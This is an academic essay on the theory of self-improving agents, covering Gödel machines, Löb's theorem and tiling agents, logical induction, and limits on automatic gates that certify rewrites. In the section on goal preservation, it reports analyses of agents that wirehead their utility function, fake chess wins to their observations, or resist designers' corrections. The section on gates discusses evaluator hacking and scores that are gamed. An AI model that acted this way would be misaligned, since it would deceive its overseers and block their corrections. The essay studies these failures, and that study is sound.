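Consistency is enough in a narrower case. Suppose the machine is closed and deterministic, it stops after a known number of cycles, such as ten billion, and its axioms describe the hardware and rewards correctly. Two finite computations then determine the values of switching and waiting, and each step of both can be proved from the axioms. If the machine proved a false target theorem, its axioms would also prove the theorem's negation, so they would be inconsistent. A consistent machine of this kind therefore proves only true target theorems. In the PA example, a deadline of ten billion cycles would protect the machine, because its axioms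 would also prove that no contradiction turns up before the deadline, by going through the whole search.

An open machine has less protection. Its axioms may include a false claim about the environment, such as "pressing this button always gives a reward of 100". Nothing contradicts the axiom until the machine presses the button and gets no reward. The state2theorem instruction can then add that observation to a proof, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including the target theorem for any *switchprog*. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because a prediction with probability below 1 can fail without contradicting anything. But the prediction can still be inaccurate. An axiom that gives the button a 99% chance of producing the reward on each press is logically compatible with any finite run of failures.

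The theorem therefore requires soundness for target theorems, meaning that every target theorem the machine proves must be true. This is weaker than general soundness, since a false theorem about prime numbers does no harm if no decision depends on it.

### A guarantee that may never apply

Even with sound axioms, Theorem 4.1 applies only to rewrites for which the machine has already proved a target theorem. A machine that never proves one satisfies Theorem 4.1 trivially. For instance, if u has the same value whatever the machine does, no strict target theorem is true, so the machine can't prove one and its code never changes.

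The machine may also be unable to prove that a good rewrite is good. Suppose its axioms are sound, and another offer pays 100 at once but carries a fine of 1,000 if anyone ever derives a contradiction from those axioms. Because the axioms are sound, nobody ever will, so accepting is worth 100. But to prove that accepting is worth more than nothing, the machine would have to prove its own axioms consistent, which Gödel's result rules out. It therefore declines the offer.

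Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is provable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches the related result that no universal procedure can certify improvements. Schmidhuber argues that such results concern infinite classes of functions, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with the limited number of events in its lifetime. He adds that we usually don't know in advance whether a problem solver has a provable improvement, and that the machine can at least look for one. This seems a fair defence of searching, but it gives no reason to expect the search to succeed.

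To justify a rewrite, the machine must prove a limit on the value of everything the old searcher might have found. This requirement makes the rewrite globally optimal, but it also makes the proof hard to find, though some proofs are short. If pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, no later discovery can beat it. If the new program does everything the old one would have done, only sooner, the machine loses nothing by switching. The proof is harder for rewrites that are plainly useful but prevent the machine from pursuing some other option, because it has to estimate the value of discoveries it has not made.

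### Which agents keep their goals?

A rewrite can replace the utility function u along with the rest of p. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine cannot install a "bogus" function that awards itself enormous rewards for doing nothing, because the target theorem uses the present u to compare making the rewrite with not making it. A machine that earns reward by factorising integers would factorise fewer of them after such a change. It might still replace u with a formula that gives the same values in fewer cycles.

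This protection depends on how an agent evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step t, their agent chooses an action in the world and either the policy or the utility function that it will have at step t + 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action given the history so far. The agent can make any such change. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ < 1 reduces the weight of later steps, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

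Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value an action. Write u(t) for the utility function at step t, π for the policy under evaluation, π(t+1) for the policy that the action installs, and V for the value of all later steps:

- hedonistic: the expected value of u(t+1) + γV, with π acting later;
- ignorant: the expected value of u(t) + γV, with π acting later;
- realistic: the expected value of u(t) + γV, with π(t+1) acting later.

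V uses the same rule at every later step, so a hedonistic agent scores each part of the future by the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents score the whole future by their present utility function.

Their main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Using invented numbers, suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10, and good play earns 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 per step.

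| Agent | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Is indifferent, so may make it by accident |
| Realistic | 5 | about 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each case. A hedonistic agent cannot do better than to install the constant function. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whichever policy it installs, so it may damage itself even though it has no incentive to. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act as well as the original would have, as measured by the original utility function.

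Their proof for the realistic agent works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to step t and considers a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, so this flaw gives installing the successor a lower expected value than installing the original policy. An optimal agent would therefore install the original policy. The successor may still contain bad instructions for situations that its own actions prevent from arising.

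The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility depend only on actions and observations, not on the modifications. It also doesn't stop the chess agent from hacking the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, because this changes the agent's observations and leaves its utility function alone. Preserving the utility function is a problem if the designers got it wrong, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning.

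The Gödel machine's target theorem has the realistic form because it uses the present u and accounts for what the new program will actually do. But Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires an agent that is optimal from the start, and a Gödel machine may begin with a poor problem solver. The machine's proof requirement also covers only changes made through *switchprog*. Everitt and colleagues also count it as self-modification when a Mars rover damages its computer by driving into a rock, and a Gödel machine's problem solver could do the same without first proving anything.

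### How small errors grow

No real agent is perfectly optimal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model to find out how much a nearly optimal agent can lose. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choices bring an expected total at most ε below the best possible. After t steps of possible self-modification, the expected future loss can be as high as

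min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The proof is short. A loss of δ that begins at step t amounts to only γ^(t−1) × δ when discounted to the first step. The initial agent's total loss is at most ε, so δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1), which gives the first term. The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the highest possible total is 100, and the agent at first falls short by no more than one part in ten thousand. The bound then doubles about every 69 steps.

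| Step | Largest expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 231 | 0.1 |
| 461 | 1 |
| 691 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of this bound. It can earn 1 or 0 at each step, and at every step it hands over to a successor. With the numbers above, each policy in the chain earns 1 until step 917, and every later policy earns 0. Measured from the first step, this collapse lowers the agent's discounted reward by slightly less than 0.01, so the first agent still counts as an ε-optimiser. With heavier discounting, the bound reaches its maximum sooner, by step 67 when γ = 0.9. The bound also applies only to the average, so the tolerance allows a successor that fails completely after an observation with probability 0.0001. If that observation comes at the first step, the agent loses everything from the second step onwards.

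Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care so little about step 918, they lose almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues worry more about designers who care about the distant future and discount it only to make planning tractable.

They find no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly inaccurate utility function, a slightly inaccurate model of the environment or a slightly low discount factor. Such an agent never installs a successor that it considers worse, so self-modification adds nothing to its losses. Those losses can still be large from the beginning. With γ = 0.99, an error of up to 0.01 in each step's utility reduces the total by at most 2 out of 100. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities at each step gives a bound of 99.5, and in an example from Tětek and colleagues, the agent loses about two-thirds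 of the total.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will perform this badly. Their model allows unlimited self-modification and no human intervention, and it assumes exponential discounting over an infinite future. They suggest that results could be quite different if errors were random rather than having a fixed upper limit.

Unlike an ε-optimiser, a Gödel machine with sound axioms never accepts a rewrite that is worse than waiting. But if its designer chooses a discounted utility function u, it can still accept one that eventually ends its earnings. With γ = 0.99, a rewrite that earns an extra 0.02 at once and nothing from the 918th cycle onwards raises u, because the later loss counts for less than 0.01. If the proof searcher would have found nothing better, that rewrite is globally optimal in the sense of Theorem 4.1. Under Schmidhuber's standard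 utility function, which has no discount factor, the machine would reject the rewrite whenever it still had more than a few cycles of normal earnings to lose.

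## Can an agent prove that its successor's proofs are safe to trust?

The easiest way for a Gödel machine to justify a new proof searcher would be to prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out when the old and new searchers use the same consistent theory. This limits the theorems an agent can prove, so an agent that acts only on proofs may be unable to approve a safe *successor* (the program that results from a self-modification).

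### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, so that it can express statements about its own proofs, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The *reflection principle* for T is the statement that whatever T proves is true. For a single statement φ, it is □φ → φ, which looks harmless. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

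In other words, T can vouch for its proofs of φ only if it already proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Let T* be T with the added axiom that φ is false. T* is consistent, because a contradiction in T* would amount to a proof of φ in T. T* also proves that T has no proof of φ, since such a proof would make φ true. That statement is equivalent to the consistency of T*, so T* proves its own consistency, which Gödel's result rules out.

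An agent can still check a particular proof despite Löb's theorem. If its successor writes out a proof of φ in T, the agent can go through it line by line and then has a proof of φ itself. The difficulty is in trusting proofs that nobody has seen yet.

### Where the agent gets stuck

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), derive the obstacle from a simple design. Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, and a suggester, which may propose a different action along with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof checks out, and the default otherwise. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that the agent never does worse than its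 fallback policy.

Now suppose the proposed action is to install a successor of the same design. Write EU′(o, a) for the expected utility of action a after the successor observes o, π′(o) for the action the successor takes, and f(o) for its default. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that, for every o, either π′(o) = f(o) or T proves EU′(o, π′(o)) ≥ EU′(o, f(o)).
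2. Whatever T proves is true, so EU′(o, π′(o)) ≥ EU′(o, f(o)) for every o.
3. The successor therefore does at least as well as its fallback policy. If that policy is at least as good as the agent's own, installing the successor is justified.

Step 2 uses the reflection principle for T. If T could prove that principle for inequalities of this form, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove all the inequalities, and so prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default. That would make the new fallback policy the worst one possible. Without the principle, the proof ends at step 1, and the agent cannot justify even a successor almost identical to itself, although an outsider can use the same argument to trust the agent.

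Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call an agent *tiling* if it approves building agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

The agent could avoid step 2 by working out what the successor will do after each observation, but an agent that can do this has little need for a successor that thinks better than it does. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) therefore asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into a formal requirement that the successor's observations, thoughts and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, as in "for every observation, whatever action the successor takes". Similarly, the programmers of a chess computer can have good reasons to expect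 it to win without knowing its moves.

### A chain of three theories

The simplest remedy is to give the agent a stronger theory than its successor's. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁.

Suppose an agent, A₂, controls a reservoir and opens the sluices only when it has a proof in T₂ that no flood will follow. It considers handing over to A₁, which has the same rule but uses T₁. From A₁'s code, A₂ proves that A₁ will open the sluices only with a proof in T₁ that no flood will follow. T₂ has the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, so A₂ can conclude that no flood will follow, and it hands over. A₁ approves A₀, which uses T₀, in the same way. If A₀ then considers handing over to a faster program that also uses T₀, it cannot approve the program in this way, because T₀ cannot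 prove its own reflection principle, which states that whatever T₀ proves is true.

| Agent | Theory | Strongest theory it can trust in a successor | Handovers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₂ | T₂ | T₁ | 2 |
| A₁ | T₁ | T₀ | 1 |
| A₀ | T₀ | None in this chain | 0 |

Fallenstein and Soares start their chain at T₇, which allows seven handovers. A longer chain would end later, but each successor can still prove less than its predecessor, even if it is faster. For example, A₂ and A₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, so they can accept a payment that carries a large fine if anyone ever derives a contradiction from T₀. A₀ can't prove this, so it has to decline the payment.

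### Too much trust

Adding the missing principle to T as an axiom, so that T contains the statement that whatever T proves is true, makes T inconsistent, by Gödel's result. Fallenstein and Soares use the *procrastination paradox* to show that this problem does not depend on the details of formal proofs.

An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons: "Suppose I wait. At the next step, I will either press the button or have found a proof that it will be pressed even if I wait again. Either way, the button gets pressed, so I can wait." The agent waits, reasons the same way at every later step, and never presses the button.

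In the formal version, pressing the button is the fallback action and has utility 1, while waiting has the utility of whatever the same agent does next. If the agent has the reflection principle for its own theory, it can prove that waiting is as good as pressing. If it uses ZFC, the proof fails and the agent presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox here, and any remedy for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier attempt, a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

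A designer could also skip the proof of trust and build in a rule to accept any successor with the same *gate*, meaning the same procedure for accepting or rejecting modifications. This works for the reservoir, because no chain of such successors causes a flood if every action that passes the gate is in fact safe. But the agent could never improve its gate, and the rule would allow the button agent to wait forever, because waiting leaves its gate unchanged.

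### Trust that does not run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed *parametric polymorphism*, which lets every generation use the same theory. The theory, Tκ, has a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. For every statement φ(κ), it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

This is weaker than the reflection principle, because trusting a proof lowers κ by one. In the reservoir example, suppose the agent acts only if it can prove in Tκ that there will be no flood for the next κ days, and it plans to hand over tomorrow to a successor with the same theory and rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only with a proof that there will be no flood for κ days after the handover. By the axiom, there will then be no flood for at least κ − 1 days after the handover. The agent can check today directly, which makes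 κ days in all, so it approves the successor. The successor can later approve its own successor by the same proof.

An outsider can see by induction that the axioms are true for every value of κ. They are vacuously true for κ = 0. If they are true for κ = n, then everything Tκ proves is true for κ = n, which is all the axioms require for κ = n + 1. The outsider can therefore conclude that there will never be a flood.

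The agent itself cannot reason as far as the outsider does. If it could prove κ > 0, the axiom would let it prove that Tκ is consistent, which Gödel's result rules out. As a commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out, such an agent can always tile but never discovers anything about κ. For all it can prove, κ is 0 and its guarantee covers no days. The method also needs a goal that divides into steps. For the goal "the button gets pressed eventually", the agent can prove only "if κ > 0, the button gets pressed", and it cannot remove the condition.

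In 2013, Fallenstein found another way to keep the chain of trusted successors from ending. He constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which an agent using Tₙ can trust a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, so there is always another theory to hand over to. Each theory can prove the consistency of the next but not its own, so the logic still gets weaker in that respect with each handover.

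The drawback is that an agent using one theory can trust the next only about statements of the form "for every k, ψ(k)", where a computer can check each ψ(k). For example, "for every k, no flood occurs up to day k" has this form, but "the button gets pressed on some day" does not, so the agent cannot use this kind of trust to justify putting off pressing the button.

Comparisons of utility can take the required form if the agent discounts the future. Suppose the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. A new action that earns 1 at the first step and 0 at the next two has a total of 0.5 after three steps and can gain at most 0.125 more. If the fallback earns 1 at each of the first two steps, its total is already 0.75, which refutes the claim that the new action is at least as good. Any false claim of this kind can be refuted after finitely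 many steps, so the claim is equivalent to an infinite list of finite checks. Fallenstein and Soares use this equivalence to justify an unlimited series of rewrites, provided the utilities and weights are computable fractions.

### Trust by degrees

Löb's theorem is about proof and does not carry over directly to probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises it each day. A statement's probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes one proof after another. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the prices kept missing a simple pattern,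 some trader could exploit the error, so the algorithm must learn the pattern.

A reasoner that trusts itself should satisfy something like

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

For example, if a reasoner that trusts itself learns that next year it will give Goldbach's conjecture a probability above 90%, it should now give the conjecture at least 90%. This requires more than expecting no change on average. A reasoner could give a statement φ a probability of 50% today and be sure that tomorrow it will give φ 0% if φ is true and 100% if φ is false. It expects no change on average, but it does not trust itself at all.

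No good reasoner satisfies the formula exactly, because of statements such as χ: "my later probability for χ will be below p." If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be above p, then it knows that χ is false and should give it a probability near 0 instead of p. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by making the condition slightly blurred. Their self-trust theorem is

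Eₙ[ 1(φ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ] ≳ p × Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ].

Here Eₙ is the expected value on day n, 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, and P_f(n) gives the probabilities on a later day, f(n). Ind rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. With p = 0.8 and a blur of 0.01, it rises between 0.80 and 0.81. ≳ means that any shortfall on the left side vanishes as n grows. The statement φ may change from day to day, as long as a computer can generate the sequence of statements efficiently.

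A logical inductor never becomes certain that its underlying theory is consistent, because it gives probability 1 in the limit only to statements that the theory proves. But if the theory is consistent, the inductor learns to expect no contradiction within any computable number of steps, which could be all the trust that an agent with a limited life needs.

But the theorem doesn't specify which action to take. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that a logical inductor is not a decision-making algorithm, uses resources inefficiently, and has its good properties only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. An agent that irreversibly hands over control to a successor on day 50 may do so while its beliefs are still unreliable. Choosing between actions also requires sensible beliefs about what would follow from actions that the agent provably will not take, and it is unclear whether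 a logical inductor has them. Finally, the inductor learns to trust later stages of the same algorithm, but a self-modifying agent may want to switch to a different one.

### Results since logical induction

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. These agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present situation.

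One version of UDT chooses a complete policy at the start. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, it is easy to show that this agent has no reason to modify itself, since it could have included the modified behaviour in its original policy. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision it cannot predict.

Another version chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or green button twice and does not remember its first choice when making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red has an expected value of $4 and green only $2. It may therefore choose red, and it could gain by modifying itself to press green.

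The main theorem assumes that such failures do not occur. Its proof compares the modified agent with one that looks the same from outside but would have taken the imposed action without being modified. That second agent cannot do better than the best combination of present and later actions. If the original agent already expects its later self to choose the later actions in that combination, it gains nothing by modifying itself.

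This agent trusts its later choice without knowing what it will be, but only under strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

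They would like to replace these assumptions with logical induction, but there are two problems. First, UDT relies on early commitments, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Second, the agent needs to assign probabilities to its own future belief states, but on any given day the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a full description of its beliefs is longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the second problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions will give a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved one.

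### How far the obstacle binds a Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an instance of their own agent design, with remaining a Gödel machine as its fallback. The obstacle then appears on both sides of the target theorem. On one side, the machine cannot prove that a new Gödel machine with the same theory will make only good rewrites. It could switch to one with a weaker theory, but they consider that undesirable.

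The machine must also consider the value of waiting. It cannot prove its theory consistent, so it cannot rule out that its present searcher will one day find a contradiction. Any target theorem would then follow, including one for the best possible program. Waiting might therefore turn out better than any given rewrite, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than waiting.

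This conclusion is too strong for Schmidhuber's design, in which lost time lowers utility. Suppose pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, and the present program will provably earn nothing for the next 1,000 cycles. Waiting then loses reward that no later discovery can recover, even a discovery that rests on a contradiction.

The machine can also justify some rewrites without settling whether its logic is sound. Suppose the factorising machine replaces the subroutine Q with Q′, which gives the same answers in half the time, and nothing else in the program depends on the clock or on the text of Q. The old and new versions then go through the same rounds of computation, but the new version's rounds are shorter. If an unsound theory leads to a disastrous rewrite in round 800, it does so in both versions. If the solver finds the factors in round 500, the new version finds them sooner.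 Because both versions rely on the same future proofs, the soundness of those proofs doesn't affect which version is better.

If the solver needs enough rounds to make up for the copying time, the new version does at least as well as the old one, which is all the relaxed target theorem requires. The strict theorem also requires a proof that the solver will eventually succeed. That may bring the problem back, because the machine would have to show that no later rewrite will stop the solver before it succeeds.

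If the new searcher tests proof techniques in a different order and so finds different rewrites, nothing cancels, and the machine has to show that those rewrites will do more good than harm. It can't safely do this by arguing that each rewrite comes with a proof of a target theorem and is therefore an improvement. That argument requires T to prove that any target theorem with a proof in T is true, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove every target theorem, including those for the worst rewrites.

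A closed, deterministic machine with accurate axioms and a limited lifetime could avoid this problem, because a proof could trace the new searcher's whole run step by step. But tracing the run takes at least as long as the run itself, and an open machine would have to repeat the work for every possible series of inputs. Some successors may have shorter safety proofs, but the machine would have to find them case by case.

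## Which improvements can no automatic test certify?

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own proofs. More broadly, no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every other rewrite, whether it relies on proofs, tests or a trained judge. A system that sends every rewrite through a gate is "bounded" in the sense that its ability can improve only in ways the gate accepts.

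### The theorems of Rice and Blum

Schmidhuber cites two classical theorems to show how a Gödel machine can face improvements that it will never prove useful.

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns what programs do, not how their text looks. If some programs have a behavioural property, such as printing 1 on input 0, and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Individual cases may still be easy, such as a program whose only instruction is "print 1".

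Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem (1967) shows that some computable tasks have no best program. For any speed-up, however large, there is a task for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that much on all but finitely many inputs. If the speed-up is exponential and the faster program takes t steps, the original takes at least 2^t. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end. Blum later proved that no algorithm can turn each program for such a task into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. A machine working on the task therefore can't have a general method for finding the next improvement, even though one always exists.

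### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* gives each program p a score, J(p), which is 1 if p halts on input 0 and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. A candidate q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is a program that reads the texts of p and q and either accepts or rejects q. It is *reliable* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Theorem 1 states that no gate that always halts is both reliable and complete.

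Suppose such a gate exists, and let p be a program that prints 0, so that J(p) = 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own text, so there is a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts, print 0. If V rejects, print 1.

Because V always halts, q always prints something. If V accepts q, then q prints 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not reliable. If V rejects q, then q prints 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

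The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. With p fixed, the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as the paper acknowledges, but the proof also constructs a specific candidate, q, on which the gate fails. The paper calls q the formal counterpart of "evaluator hacking", in which a system learns to satisfy a test instead of its purpose. The comparison is loose, because evaluator hacking is a way of getting accepted, whereas q is good only when the gate rejects it.

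No gate can always find an improvement when one exists, even though this is an easier job than judging every candidate. Suppose a searcher receives the code of a generator, a program that produces proposals, and must return an improving proposal whenever there is one. It fails on a generator that proposes a program q first and copies of p ever after. This q runs the searcher on the generator, prints 0 if the searcher returns q, and prints 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement proposed, and the searcher has missed it.

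Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3. Its possible runs form a tree that branches at each toss. The tree must be finite, since an infinite tree of this kind would contain an endless path, meaning a run that never halts. An ordinary program can therefore follow every branch, add up the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a reliable and complete deterministic gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

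Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because the person's judgement is external input.

### What a time limit restores

An automatic test can certify improvements if the score has a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p prints 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A gate can run both programs for T steps and compare the results. A searcher can do the same for a fixed number of proposals if it also limits the time for generating each one. Both are reliable and complete for J_T within those limits. The limits may vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

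The candidate q no longer causes a contradiction. To compute the gate's output, q would have to run the gate, which runs q for up to T steps. So q cannot print anything within T steps. It scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses a Rice-style argument to claim that no computable procedure can reliably and completely certify general intelligence, even when an agent tries to certify its own. The scope of this claim depends on the definition of general intelligence, which Majumdar defines relative to a family of tasks and a budget of resources. If the tasks were finite in number and computable, and every run had a time limit, exhaustive testing could determine whether an agent met the definition.

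A known lifetime also makes the usefulness of a rewrite decidable for a closed Gödel machine, which supports Schmidhuber's reply to the objection from Rice's theorem. But simulating one candidate rewrite to the end could use up all the machine's remaining cycles.

### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

A gate with a time limit guarantees improvement only in the score it measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives an example in which this score rises with every rewrite while the true score falls.

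Suppose there are ten tasks, and a program succeeds at a task if it eventually prints 1. The true score counts all successes, and the measured score counts only those within T steps. The original program succeeds at every task but idles for T + 1 steps first. Each rewrite makes one slow success fast and turns another into a failure.

| Rewrites so far | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Measured score | True score |
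|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five rewrites, and each does improve the measured score. No candidate refers to itself or to the gate. The score doesn't show the loss because the time limit ends the evaluation before the slow successes occur. A longer limit would reveal them, so the paper suggests using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one.

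Whether anything has been lost depends on what the designer wants. If an answer after T steps is worthless, the measured score is the right one and the fifth rewrite leaves the best program. Every fast success is a success, so the true score in this example can never drop below the measured one, and the two meet at 5. With a test that sometimes counts failures as successes, the true score could drop below the measured one.

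### Gates that may run forever

Theorem 1 assumes that the gate always halts. A gate that may run forever can accept exactly the improvements in the simplest case. Suppose the base program p scores 0, for example by printing 0. The gate runs a candidate program q on input 0 and accepts if q prints 1. It never accepts a program that scores 0 and eventually accepts every program that scores 1, but it runs forever if q does.

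The self-referential candidate is not a problem for this gate. The candidate runs the gate, which runs the candidate again, and this repeats forever without printing anything. The candidate therefore scores 0, and the gate never accepts it.

This works because a program that scores 1 eventually shows that it does. No finite run can show that a program halts on *every* input, and this harder property defeats even a gate that may run forever. Let a program score 1 if it halts on every input and 0 otherwise, and let the base program be one that never halts. Now consider a candidate q that does the following on input n:

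1. Run the gate on q for n steps.
2. If the gate has accepted by then, loop forever. Otherwise, halt.

Suppose the gate accepts q after 5,000 steps. Then q loops forever on input 5,000 and every larger input, so the gate has accepted a program that scores 0. If the gate never accepts q, then q halts on every input, and the gate has missed an improvement. With the simple score, q had only one run and had to wait for the gate's decision. Here q has infinitely many inputs, so it can wait a little longer on each while keeping each wait finite.

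### What the Gödel machine gives up

A gate that accepts a rewrite only with a proof from sound axioms is reliable, so it must be incomplete. For example, a gate that requires a proof that a program halts on every input never accepts the candidate q just described. If such a proof existed for q, q would loop on large inputs, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Sound axioms can't prove anything false, so no such proof exists, and q therefore halts on every input.

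Schmidhuber plays down such losses because, without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". But here, anyone who trusts the gate's axioms can follow the argument and see that q halts on every input. The argument assumes that those axioms are sound, an assumption the gate lacks. Adding it would let the gate accept q, but the same construction would then produce a new candidate that the stronger gate would not accept.

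*The Self-Improvement Problem* argues that a proof-based gate misses infinitely many improvements even with the simple score. This is true if the base program can vary. For example, a base program p could search for a contradiction in the gate's axioms and print 1 if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, p never prints anything and scores 0, so every program that prints 1 is an improvement. The gate cannot prove that any of them is an improvement, because it would have to prove its own axioms consistent.

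But these particular misses are avoidable. No program can score more than 1, so the gate can prove that a program that prints 1 is at least as good as p. The gate could then accept the rewrite under the relaxed target theorem, which requires only a proof that the change does no harm.

### When self-modification outruns the data

A gate that judges by examples can also pass a candidate that did well on a finite sample by luck. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that can enlarge the family of models from which it chooses. The learner makes an edit when it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility, so it is more short-sighted than a Gödel machine, whose proof has to cover the whole future.

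The size of the family matters because a large enough family can fit anything. A family of yes/no classifiers *shatters* a set of n points if, for each of the 2^n ways to label them, some classifier in the family produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of the family, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the rules "label x yes if x is at least k" shatter any single point. They don't shatter any pair, because no such rule labels the smaller number yes and the larger no, so their VC dimension is 1. Classifiers that use the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d have VC dimension d + 1, because the polynomial can change sign up to d times. If a family shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

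Wang and colleagues call a family *learnable* if some number of examples, the same for every distribution of the data, is enough to bring the learner's error rate within ε of the lowest in the family with probability at least 1 − δ. By a classical theorem, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is at most K, the number of examples required is of order (K + log(1/δ))/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

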